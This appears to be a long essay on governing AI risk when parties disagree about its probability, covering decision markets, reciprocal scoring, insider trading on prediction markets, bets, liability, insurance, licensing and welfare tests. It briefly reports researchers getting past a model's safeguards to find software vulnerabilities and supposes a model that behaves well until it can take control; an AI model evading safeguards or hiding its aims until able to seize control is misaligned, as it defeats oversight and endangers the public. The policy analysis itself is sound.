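Suppose there is a 30% chance that next year brings alarming evidence about AI. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the government will pause, and the chance of an accident is 40% without a pause and 20% with one. If it doesn't, there is only a 10% chance that the government will pause, and the chance of an accident is 4% without a pause and 2% with one. A pause halves the risk in both cases. But because most pauses happen in alarming years, the overall chance of an accident is 16% given a pause and 7% without one. If market prices matched these two overall figures, a government that followed them would reject a pause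 even though it would lower the risk.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) make the same point about COVID-19 mask mandates in *Reciprocal Scoring*. A forecaster could be sure that a mandate would save lives and still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments were more likely to impose mandates when many people were dying.

One remedy is to make some of the decisions at random. If the government tossed a coin, the prices in the AI example would be 7.4% with a pause and 14.8% without, correctly showing that a pause halves the danger. A government could promise to toss the coin in one case out of 20 and cancel every bet in the other 19. But traders would then have little reason to research a question, since their bets on it would probably be cancelled, and no government is likely to decide on an AI pause by tossing a coin.

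This problem doesn't affect the conditional forecasts that a negotiator collects about an evaluator's findings, because she wants to know what the parties would learn from each finding, not what it would cause.

Decision markets are also open to manipulation. A lab that would lose billions from a pause could spend a few million on trades that make the pause look dangerous. Other traders could profit by correcting the price, but only if they are confident and rich enough to bet against the lab. The case for using these markets in AI policy is still mostly theoretical.

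### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger and colleagues avoid the problem with conditional prices by asking what would happen if a government introduced a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. If the government doesn't introduce the policy, nobody will find out who was right. The researchers therefore propose reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. One version divides skilled forecasters into two teams and pays each person more the closer their answer is to the other team's median.

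Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might encourage honest answers. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to give.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They promised one group prizes for matching the actual results, and another group prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that nobody would score its answers.

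| Basis for the prizes | Accuracy of the median forecaster (higher is better) | Accuracy including stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Actual results | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Random draw | 0.34 | 0.32 |

For short-term questions, reciprocal scoring worked nearly as well as scoring against actual outcomes. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters used it to estimate how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' answers converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting recommendations stand up well in hindsight. This is weaker evidence than the first study's, because nobody can observe what the untried policies would have done.

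The method can fail if forecasters are lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each would arrive at 500 million after serious work, 100 million after a quick search, and zero with no work at all. If they win a prize only when all three answers match, they could settle on any of these numbers. One forecaster who is known to work hard can prevent them from settling on a lazy answer, because the others then have to work hard to match hers.

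That solution assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, which Karger and colleagues describe as a common prior. Parties who disagree about AI risk may lack one. After careful work, a worried forecaster might reach 20% and a confident one 1%. A panel of six worried members and five confident ones would then have a median of 20%. Replacing one worried member with a confident one would lower it to 1%, so whoever picks the panel would decide the answer.

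Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using information that the other team lacks, because it won't affect that team's answer. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams would help when the information is in an obscure article, but not when it is a lab's confidential test results, which no outsider is likely to find. Friends on opposing teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers have to keep the teams anonymous.

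The method may be more useful for testing whether each side understands the other. A confident forecaster who correctly predicts the worried side's estimate of 20% shows that she knows its case, whatever she believes. Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock suggest wider uses in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), such as rewarding people who can predict which questions others will find informative. A negotiator could use those predictions to choose which questions to test first.

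### Markets on AI in 2025 and 2026

Prediction markets have become a large business. NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) reports billions of dollars of betting on everything from sports and elections to what executives say on earnings calls. Much less money is bet directly on AI catastrophe. Caplan, Grilo and their opponents put up a combined total of less than $15,000 in advance payments.

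Forecasting tournaments offer a clearer record of accuracy on AI questions than these private bets, most of which haven't come due. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated AI progress, and their short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk. So even if a market had predicted product launches very well, its estimates of extinction risk would be doubtful.

Disputes can arise even about simple questions. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, has offered contracts on which company has the best AI model at the end of a month. It settles them using a public leaderboard based on users' votes. In August 2025, OpenAI's new GPT-5 led the leaderboard's default ranking. But Google led the version the contract used, which didn't correct for writing style. Traders who had judged the models correctly could lose because they hadn't read the rules.

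Some of the people with the best information work at the labs. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report. Suspicious trades also occurred around the release dates of GPT-5 and the company's video generator, Sora. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports 77 suspicious positions across 60 accounts.

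In May 2026, American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. They allege that he used confidential data to bet about $2.75 million on Google-related markets in late 2025 and made a profit of about $1.2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. These markets concerned Google's annual list of popular searches, not the safety of its models. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) takes the case as a sign that American authorities will pursue such trading anywhere in the world.

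Insider trading can make a price more accurate, and a regulator might be glad to learn from a market that a lab's staff expect an accident. But ordinary traders will stop betting if they keep losing to insiders, as the no-trade theorem would suggest. An enemy can also learn from the price. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, reports that insider bets are already exposing military plans in this way. A market on whether a government will seize a lab's computers could give the lab time to move them.

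The law is also unsettled. In the United States, contracts on a registered exchange fall under the Commodity Exchange Act and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC) rules (Levin, Deegan and colleagues 2026, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*). Many states argue that sports contracts on Kalshi, another large market, are gambling and should fall under state law. A federal appeals court sided with Kalshi in April 2026 (Grigera Naón 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*).

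Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, reports that by 9 November three appeals courts had split two to one and three petitions were pending at the Supreme Court. In late October, the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. These cases are mostly about sports, so it isn't clear how they would affect contracts on AI.

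No government or leading lab appears to have staked money on its own estimate of AI risk. Governments have paid for forecasting research, including the work of Karger and colleagues, which an American intelligence research agency helped fund. But public betting on disasters is politically awkward. Hanson helped design a planned Pentagon market on events in the Middle East, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2003, the day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism.

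### Choosing a question worth betting on

A bet can show that a party believes what it says about risk. In the bargaining example, a state gained by pretending to see little danger. A negotiator could offer such a state a bet at odds that would look favorable only to a party that really saw little danger. The stake has to be large. The state received 62 instead of 50 by bluffing successfully, so it would accept an expected loss of 5 on the bet to keep bluffing. A neutral bank would also have to hold the stakes in a bet between governments.

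Bets can also compensate the worried side. If it wins when an evaluator finds a dangerous ability, it receives money for safety work when it thinks that work has become urgent. It might therefore pay more for the contract than its own probability estimate justifies, as people do for insurance, and the price would then overstate how likely it thinks the finding is.

People who stand to lose money tend to state their claims more carefully. A lab has to specify what it means by "dangerous" or "soon" before it can agree on the wording of a bet.

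A negotiator can use a table like this one to compare possible questions before proposing a bet. The first column uses the invented forecasts for the self-copying test, and the last uses the terms of Caplan's bet with Colbourn.

| What to check | Evaluator finds a self-copying model within 18 months | 15% growth in one year by the end of 2033 | Extinction before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the parties' probabilities far enough apart? | Yes, 60% and 10% | Yes, if they fall on either side of 20% | Yes, if they fall on either side of about 46% |
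| Would the answer change anyone's estimate of catastrophe? | Yes, especially the worried party's | Probably not much | Only by surviving |
| Will it come in time to affect decisions? | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| Can the winner collect? | Yes, if both leave deposits | Yes, if the loser can still pay | Only if the confident side pays first and the worried side repays |
| Can both sides trust the judge? | Only an independent one | Mostly, since the figures are public | Yes |
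| Could anyone profit by causing or hiding the event? | Yes, a lab or its staff | Hardly | Hardly |

Even a well-chosen bet won't settle a difference in priors. If the evaluator finds a self-copying model, the confident party pays $100 on a contract it sold for $35. But it had given the finding a 10% chance, so it can reasonably think it was unlucky. By the parties' own forecasts, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe would then be slightly further apart than before they bet.

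## Applying one estimate of the risk to everyone through licences, liability and insurance

After two parties settle a bet, each can still act on its own estimate of the risk. A government can instead hold every developer under its authority to a single estimate, though whose estimate is used depends largely on the policy it chooses. A regulator that issues licences or taxes risky releases uses its own estimate of the probability of harm. If developers only have to pay for harm after it happens, each uses its own estimate to decide how careful to be. If they must buy insurance against that harm, the insurer uses its estimate to set the price.

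### The same accident at different prices

Suppose an accident with a new AI model would cause $100 billion of damage, and releasing the model would earn its developer $1 billion. One lab puts the chance of the accident at 0.1% and another at 10%. An insurer puts it at 2% for either lab, and a regulator at 0.5%. The table assumes that only one instrument applies at a time and that the labs care only about profit.

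| Instrument | Expected cost to the confident lab | Expected cost to the worried lab | Who releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after an accident | $100 million | $10 billion | Only the confident lab |
| Compulsory insurance, before the insurer's own costs | $2 billion | $2 billion | Neither |
| Tax equal to the damage the regulator expects | $500 million | $500 million | Both |

A licence would have the same result as the tax here, because a regulator that expected a release worth $1 billion to cause $500 million of damage would approve it.

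Liability restrains the confident lab least, and that lab is also the most likely to release. This isn't a fault if the lab reached its 0.1% risk estimate by running good tests that nobody else has seen, because the party that knows most is then making the decision. But if both labs have the same evidence and different priors, liability leaves the decision to whichever started out more optimistic.

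The instruments also affect how much labs spend on precautions. Under liability, a measure that halves the chance of an accident is worth $50 million to the confident lab and $5 billion to the worried one. Under compulsory insurance, it saves either lab $1 billion if the insurer inspects the lab and lowers the premium. If the premium doesn't depend on the lab's precautions, a fully insured lab saves nothing by taking them.

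Insurers can disagree about the risk too, and a large insurance requirement brings in the more worried ones. Suppose five insurers put the chance of the accident at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8%. If any one of them could cover the whole $100 billion, the most optimistic would set the price, at about $500 million. If each could cover only $20 billion, the lab would need all five and would pay about $3.1 billion.

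### A deposit from whoever deploys first

In Tan's race between two countries, the harm from a catastrophe, D, cancels out. Tan proposes adding a liability, L, that falls only on the country that deploys. Leading then beats following when

(1 − p)V − I − pL

is positive, where I is the cost of deploying. L appears in only one country's payoff, so it doesn't cancel.

In the earlier example, V was 100, I was 5, D was 1,000 and p was 10%, which made leading better than following by 85. A liability of 850 removes that advantage. Tan's target is higher because he wants countries to deploy only when the two of them together expect to gain. Each country loses D in a catastrophe, so the liability has to be 2D, or 2,000 here. A country would then deploy only if the prize were worth more than about 228.

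Nobody could collect this money after a true catastrophe, so Tan wants the deploying country or company to deposit it beforehand with an independent custodian. The depositor would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

Tan's formula doesn't match this description, and the mismatch matters when parties have different priors. The formula multiplies the liability by the deployer's own p. A country that puts p at 1% would count a liability of 2,000 as 20, and would still prefer leading, by a margin of 74. But if it is certain to lose the deposit for deploying without a certificate, it counts the full 2,000 whatever its p. The certifier's judgement then decides whether it deploys, so the deposit works like a licence.

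The deposit can also be much smaller, because it only has to match the gain from leading, not the harm from a catastrophe. In this example, a country that considers itself as safe as its rival can prefer leading by at most 95, even if it sees no danger at all. A deposit of 95 would therefore be enough to stop any such country from deploying without a certificate.

Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and treats a deposit of twice the damage as a target for accidents that people would survive. Smaller deposits would discourage some unsafe deployments, but a country that expects AGI to give it lasting dominance may think even a huge deposit is worth paying. Tan therefore also wants to reduce what the winner gains.

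### Sharing the prize

If the follower were sure to receive half the value of a safe AGI, neither country would have a reason to deploy first. Tan calculates the share at which countries deploy only when both together would gain. With S as the follower's share, it is

S = pD / (I + 2pD),

or about 49% in the example.

Sharing the prize has an advantage over liability when the parties disagree about the risk, p. With a prize of 100, a country that puts p at 1% or 10% stops preferring to lead when the follower's share reaches 47%. For a country that puts p at 50%, the figure is 45%. An agreement on the share would therefore remove the fear of losing for all of them, even if they still disagreed about p.

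Sharing the prize would end the race but not the unilateralist's curse, because the more confident country would still deploy. At that share, the country that puts the risk at 1% expects to gain about 37 by deploying, so it goes ahead even though it no longer fears its rival. The country that puts the risk at 10% expects to lose more than 50 and waits.

Companies could share the prize through a windfall clause, a promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead over the next firm divided by the firms' "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a disaster.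 Lead is measured in units such that complete safety uses up a lead of 1.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and each firm thinks a rival's victory would be 80% as bad as a disaster. The winner then has only a 0.2/0.8 = 25% chance of avoiding disaster. Now suppose they all pledge 80% of the prize to causes they like fairly well, so that donating it seems only 20% as bad as a disaster. Losing matters less, and the effective enmity falls to

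0.8 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.19.

This is less than the lead, so the winner makes its system completely safe. The winner's expected payoff rises from 25% of the prize's value to 84%, because it values the donations and no longer risks destroying everything. The loser's expected payoff rises from 5% to 68%.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from signing the clause in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. Once firms learn who is ahead, they rarely want to withdraw. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no firm would give up money alone. Enforcing it is harder, since a firm that wins on this scale might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

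The firms in this model agree about the danger. If they disagreed, a firm that saw little danger would expect to gain little from a safer race, and it could block the clause for everyone by refusing to sign. A firm that doubted AI would ever produce such profits would expect to lose almost nothing by signing. The hardest firm to recruit would be one that expected enormous profits and hardly any risk.

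### Harm that nobody could pay for

Bankruptcy limits how much liability can deter a lab. If the worried lab in the first example owns only $20 billion, its expected loss from a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of damage is $2 billion, not $10 billion. In an essay for Noema, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm might be even greater.

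Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for, a court would add punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, to cover the disasters that the same conduct risked. If the court decided that there would be one disaster costing $10 trillion for every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind, it would add $10 billion to the damages for each ordinary accident.

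The court then estimates how often such accidents come with a disaster, so the developer only has to estimate its chance of having an accident. Developers probably disagree less about accidents, which happen often enough to be counted. Two labs whose estimates of the chance of disaster differ a hundredfold might put the chance of an accident this year at 5% and 20%, and so expect to pay $500 million and $2 billion. But the court would have little data behind its figure of one in 1,000, and a judge with a different prior could easily choose one in 100,000.

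The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it would be to apply one estimate of the risk through liability. A court would have had to decide how much worse the same failure could have been, and the commentators who drew opposite lessons from the break-in would presumably have given very different answers.

American law would have to change first. In a summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil names two obstacles: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays even if nobody can show that it was careless. The law already applies strict liability to people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. Weil also wants insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as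 a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the scheme can deter only disasters that come with smaller, more likely accidents. If a model behaved well until it could take control, courts would have no earlier accident to punish. Labs might also learn to prevent or hide the small accidents without making a disaster less likely.

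Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. Weil's case is strong where developers know more than regulators but weaker where they are only more confident, because even punitive damages leave a developer to judge its own chance of an accident.

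### What insurers offered and excluded

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it, and in 2025 and 2026 many were moving away from covering AI. General liability policies cover injury and damage that a business causes to others. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from these policies. Insurers had already shown great interest in the wording, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The law firm Jones Day (2026) warned policyholders to expect wide adoption, though cyber or property policies might still pay for some losses involving AI.

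The insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and people who manage money for others. The wording reproduced in Policyholder Pulse excludes claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI, or from a company's statements about AI. Some insurers offer explicit AI cover, but the law firm Fenwick describes exclusions as more common. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a prediction that some insurers may instead use the uncertainty to charge an additional premium. It adds that customers renewing their policies may influence how far the exclusions spread.

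These exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses and don't show that insurers expect a catastrophe. An insurer may refuse cover because it has no record of past losses to base a price on. It may also fear that thousands of customers using the same model will claim at once.

If a government makes insurance compulsory and nobody will sell the cover, for whatever reason, the requirement becomes a ban, even though no insurer has stated a probability. The government could sell the cover itself, but it would then be setting the price from its own estimate of the risk.

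### How Washington acted on its own estimate

In 2026 the Trump administration took control of some model releases while denying that it wanted a licensing system. President Trump postponed a broader order planned for 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory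 licensing.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

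Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

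On this question, a lab known for its warnings about AI was confident, while an administration that dismisses such warnings was worried. A party can be worried about hackers and confident about loss of control, so a negotiator has to ask for its estimate of each danger separately.

The government published neither its directive nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised government testers expanded early access to some future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard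 Lutnick said the government had been making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Writers with different politics had reached the same conclusion by the end of June, for example in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner noted in October, in *The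 Many Open Questions* (2026), that outsiders still couldn't tell which models the framework covers.

### Arguments over the power to block a release

A regulator that can block a release can act before anyone is hurt, which matters most when nobody could pay for the harm. It also takes the decision to release away from the most confident developer. Its rules cover labs that never agreed to them, unlike the triggers in labs' voluntary safety policies.

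Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, even though a government directive made it withdraw two of its own. Two days before the directive, it had asked Congress to require independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). On the day it withdrew the models, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe ones, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order's government benchmark is a sound base for mandatory rules.

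The main argument against the power is that a mistake in a single estimate affects everyone it is applied to, and nobody can correct an estimate that the government keeps secret. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, an arbitrary system that acts only after release. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it feared the model or wanted to punish the company. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model but approves a model from a competitor his family has invested in. He still thinks Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. According to Stratfor, OpenAI complied but said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

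The regulator can also be the confident party. The regulator in the first example, who puts the risk at 0.5%, would license both labs even if the true chance of an accident were 10%. The June order has a similar weakness, because its test measures only hacking ability. A model could be well below the threshold and still be hard to control.

A confident regulator does more damage if its estimate replaces everyone else's. Trump has urged Congress to override state AI laws. Anthropic asked Congress not to override them without passing a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). If Congress simply overrode the state laws, the more worried states could no longer act on their own estimates. A licence that protected its holder from lawsuits would also replace the estimates of courts and insurers with the regulator's.

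A government can guard against this by using the instruments together. The regulator, which estimates the risk at 0.5%, would approve both labs' releases, but a separate insurance requirement priced on an estimate of 2% would still stop them. The institution with the highest estimate then decides, which makes it more likely that safe releases will be blocked. Confident developers will object, and they will be right to if the insurer's estimate is higher only because it knows less.

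### Beyond the border

None of these instruments binds a rival state. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable, so the American directive couldn't eliminate that ability. Stefanie Kam, who studies China at a Singapore university, says in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) that sweeping controls of this kind could push innovation offshore while China advances.

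Liability imposed on only one country could fail to reduce the risk. With Tan's numbers, a country that alone faces a liability of slightly more than 850 prefers to follow, and its rival deploys instead. The first country gives up the prize, but the chance of catastrophe is still 10%, or 20% if the rival is less careful.

A government can require insurance or a safety certificate from any foreign company that wants to sell in its market, and a company that needs those customers may comply. This wouldn't affect a foreign lab that works only for its own government, unless that government imposed the same requirement.

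## Judging an arrangement without knowing whose beliefs are right

People can all consent to an arrangement and still end up worse off. Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which says that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. The principle is convincing when people differ only in their tastes. If Alice has a banana but prefers apples, and Bob has an apple but prefers bananas, both gain by swapping. The principle is less convincing when each person agrees only because they think the other is mistaken.

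### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a small, traditional country that could build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to bring in so many people and products that the old way of life will end, which they would welcome. The rest expect it only to make life a little more convenient for the poor, and they want the old way of life to survive. Everyone wants the bridge, but they can't all be right about what it will do. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and thinks an outside organisation shouldn't treat it as a reason to pay for the bridge.

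Two governments with opposite goals could both support a joint AI research centre because they disagree about what it will do. Suppose the first wants to slow AI down and is 80% sure the centre will do so, while the second wants to speed AI up and is 80% sure the centre will do that. If each values the result it wants at 10 and the opposite at −10, each expects to gain 6. But whether the centre slows AI down or speeds it up, one government gains 10 and the other loses 10.

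The rules of such a centre could have the same defect. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two camps that both support a two-thirds voting rule because each believes more than two thirds of voters are on its side. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* mentions a more serious case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

A bridge with spuriously unanimous support may still be a good idea, but an observer has to judge it on other grounds.

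People can also support an arrangement for different reasons that don't conflict. One government may want an AI incident channel because it fears hackers, and another because it fears losing control of AI. Both dangers could be real, so the channel could help both governments. Mongin doubts that agreement counts in an arrangement's favor unless people agree for the same reasons, but agreement based on conflicting beliefs is the clearer problem.

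### The pillow bet

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, begin with a bet between Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Joe put the chance that it was natural at 90%, and Bob put it at 10%. The loser would pay the winner $100. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would then spend $50 on a new one. Each expected to gain

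0.9 × (100 − 50) − 0.1 × 100 = $35.

Both therefore wanted to bet. But whoever won, the bet would only move $100 from one to the other, and they would have to spend $50 replacing a good pillow. An observer can work out that they would lose $50 between them without knowing anything about pillows.

By Joe's estimate, he would gain $35 on average and Bob would lose $85, so both would have done better if Bob had given Joe $80 and left the pillow alone. By Bob's estimate, both would have done better if Joe had given Bob $80. They would never have agreed on who should pay, but by either man's beliefs the bet was wasteful, unless they enjoyed betting enough to justify the cost. An observer could find that out by asking them.

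Brunnermeier and colleagues find the same kind of loss in speculative bubbles when high share prices lead companies to invest too much.

### Three tests

Brunnermeier and colleagues turn this reasoning into a belief-neutral test that uses each party's beliefs and every weighted average of them. One arrangement is better than another if the parties' total expected welfare is at least as high under all of these beliefs and higher under at least one. A second version does not add up different people's welfare. An arrangement is inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can vary with the belief, as the $80 gift did.

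*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test with two conditions for judging a change. Everyone involved must prefer the change given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief that, if they all shared it, would still lead them all to prefer the change. Nobody has to actually hold that belief.

Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk the $1 million needed to start. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30%, but he provides the money in return for half the profit. He stands to gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so the deal is worth it to him if the chance of success is above about 18%. Agnes risks nothing, so both would want the deal even if they agreed that the chance was 30%. The deal passes because it doesn't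 depend on their disagreement. The pillow bet fails because no single belief would make both Joe and Bob want it.

The unanimity test, from *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013), is more demanding. Each person must believe that the change benefits everyone involved, including themselves. Barry's deal with Agnes passes this test too. But suppose the founder, now called Ada, has to work 16 hours a day for three years, and she values that time at $2 million. The deal is then worthwhile for her only if the chance of success is above 44%. Her investor, who puts it at 30%, expects to profit but thinks the deal is bad for Ada, so it fails the unanimity test. It still passes the no-betting test, because both would want the deal if they agreed that the chance of success was 90%.

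A regulator can use the no-betting test without knowing what the parties believe, as long as it knows that they consent and what each would gain or lose in every possible outcome. This is useful when a lab has reasons to misstate its estimate of the risk, since the unanimity test requires knowing the parties' beliefs.

A change passes these two tests only if everyone wants it, so neither test can show that Joe and Bob would be better off not betting. The belief-neutral test can, because it doesn't depend on what people prefer given their own beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this is paternalistic.

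The no-betting test can also be too permissive. Gilboa and colleagues allow beliefs that none of the parties holds, because once it is clear that some of them are wrong, all of them might be. But they concede that the result can then depend on which outcomes are listed as possible. A bet that failed the test can pass if someone adds an outcome in which the change brings everyone eternal bliss, because a shared belief could give that outcome enough probability. People do discuss such outcomes for AI, so a regulator would need to settle the list before hearing from the developers.

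Another problem is that each stage of a project can pass the no-betting test when the whole project would fail it. In an example from Gayer and colleagues with two parties and two possible states of the world, both parties would accept the first step if they put the chance of state 1 between 33% and 40%, and the second if they put it between 60% and 67%. Each step therefore passes, but the two together fail because one party would accept the combination only if the chance were above 50%, and the other only if it were below. Approval in stages can't turn a safe starting position into a pure bet if each step only redistributes a fixed total, but AI projects rarely have a fixed total.

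### The race as a bet that loses money

None of these economists applied the tests to AI, so this example extends their work. Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100. They could split it equally, but each is 80% sure of winning a race. Racing costs each lab 15 in duplicated work and rushed training. Each expects 80 − 15 = 65 from racing, compared with 50 from splitting, so both prefer to race.

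| Belief used | Lab A's result | Lab B's result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, if A has an 80% chance of winning | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Race, if the chances are even | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Race, if B has an 80% chance of winning | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Equal split, by any belief | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Like the pillow bet, the race reduces the total under any shared belief, in this case from 100 to 70, so a planner using the belief-neutral test would prefer the split. The race also fails the no-betting test because no single estimate of A's chance of winning would make both labs want it. A would want it only if that chance were above 65%, and B only if it were below 35%. The race fails the unanimity test because each lab expects the other to end up with 5.

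Showing the labs this table may not stop them from racing. Each would still demand at least 65, and there is only 100 to divide, so no split would satisfy both. The belief-neutral test is more useful to a government with authority over both labs, because it could stop the race without deciding who was ahead.

The government would also have to count the effects on everyone else, because two companies that agree to share a market often benefit at their customers' expense. If the race made AI cheaper and brought customers a benefit worth 40, the total would be 110 and the race would be better than the split.

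The test also may not suit differing priors at all. Brunnermeier and colleagues designed it for cases where a planner is sure that some people's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and they set aside honest differences in priors. Both labs may have reasoned carefully, but their chances of winning can't both be 80%, and the 30 is lost however they reached their estimates.

### When the danger itself is in dispute

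The belief-neutral test works in this example because everyone agrees on the cost of racing. Brunnermeier and colleagues change the pillow bet to show what happens otherwise. Joe still thinks the filling is probably natural, but Bob now puts a 90% chance on its being poisonous. Removing a poisonous pillow from the public would be worth $100 to society. By Joe's belief, the bet loses $35 on average, since

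0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 100 = −35.

By Bob's belief, it gains $85. The belief-neutral test gives no answer.

A dispute about catastrophe has the same structure. Suppose racing no longer wastes anything. It brings AI sooner, which raises the prize from 100 to 120, but it may cause a catastrophe that destroys the prize and costs the two labs 400 between them. If p is the chance of catastrophe, racing is worth a total of

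120(1 − p) − 400p = 120 − 520p.

The race is worth more than 100 only if p is below about 3.8%. A confident lab that puts p at 1% values the race at 114.8, while a worried lab that puts p at 20% values it at 16. The confident lab therefore expects racing to be better than splitting, and the worried lab expects it to be much worse. The race also fails the other two tests, because the worried lab objects.

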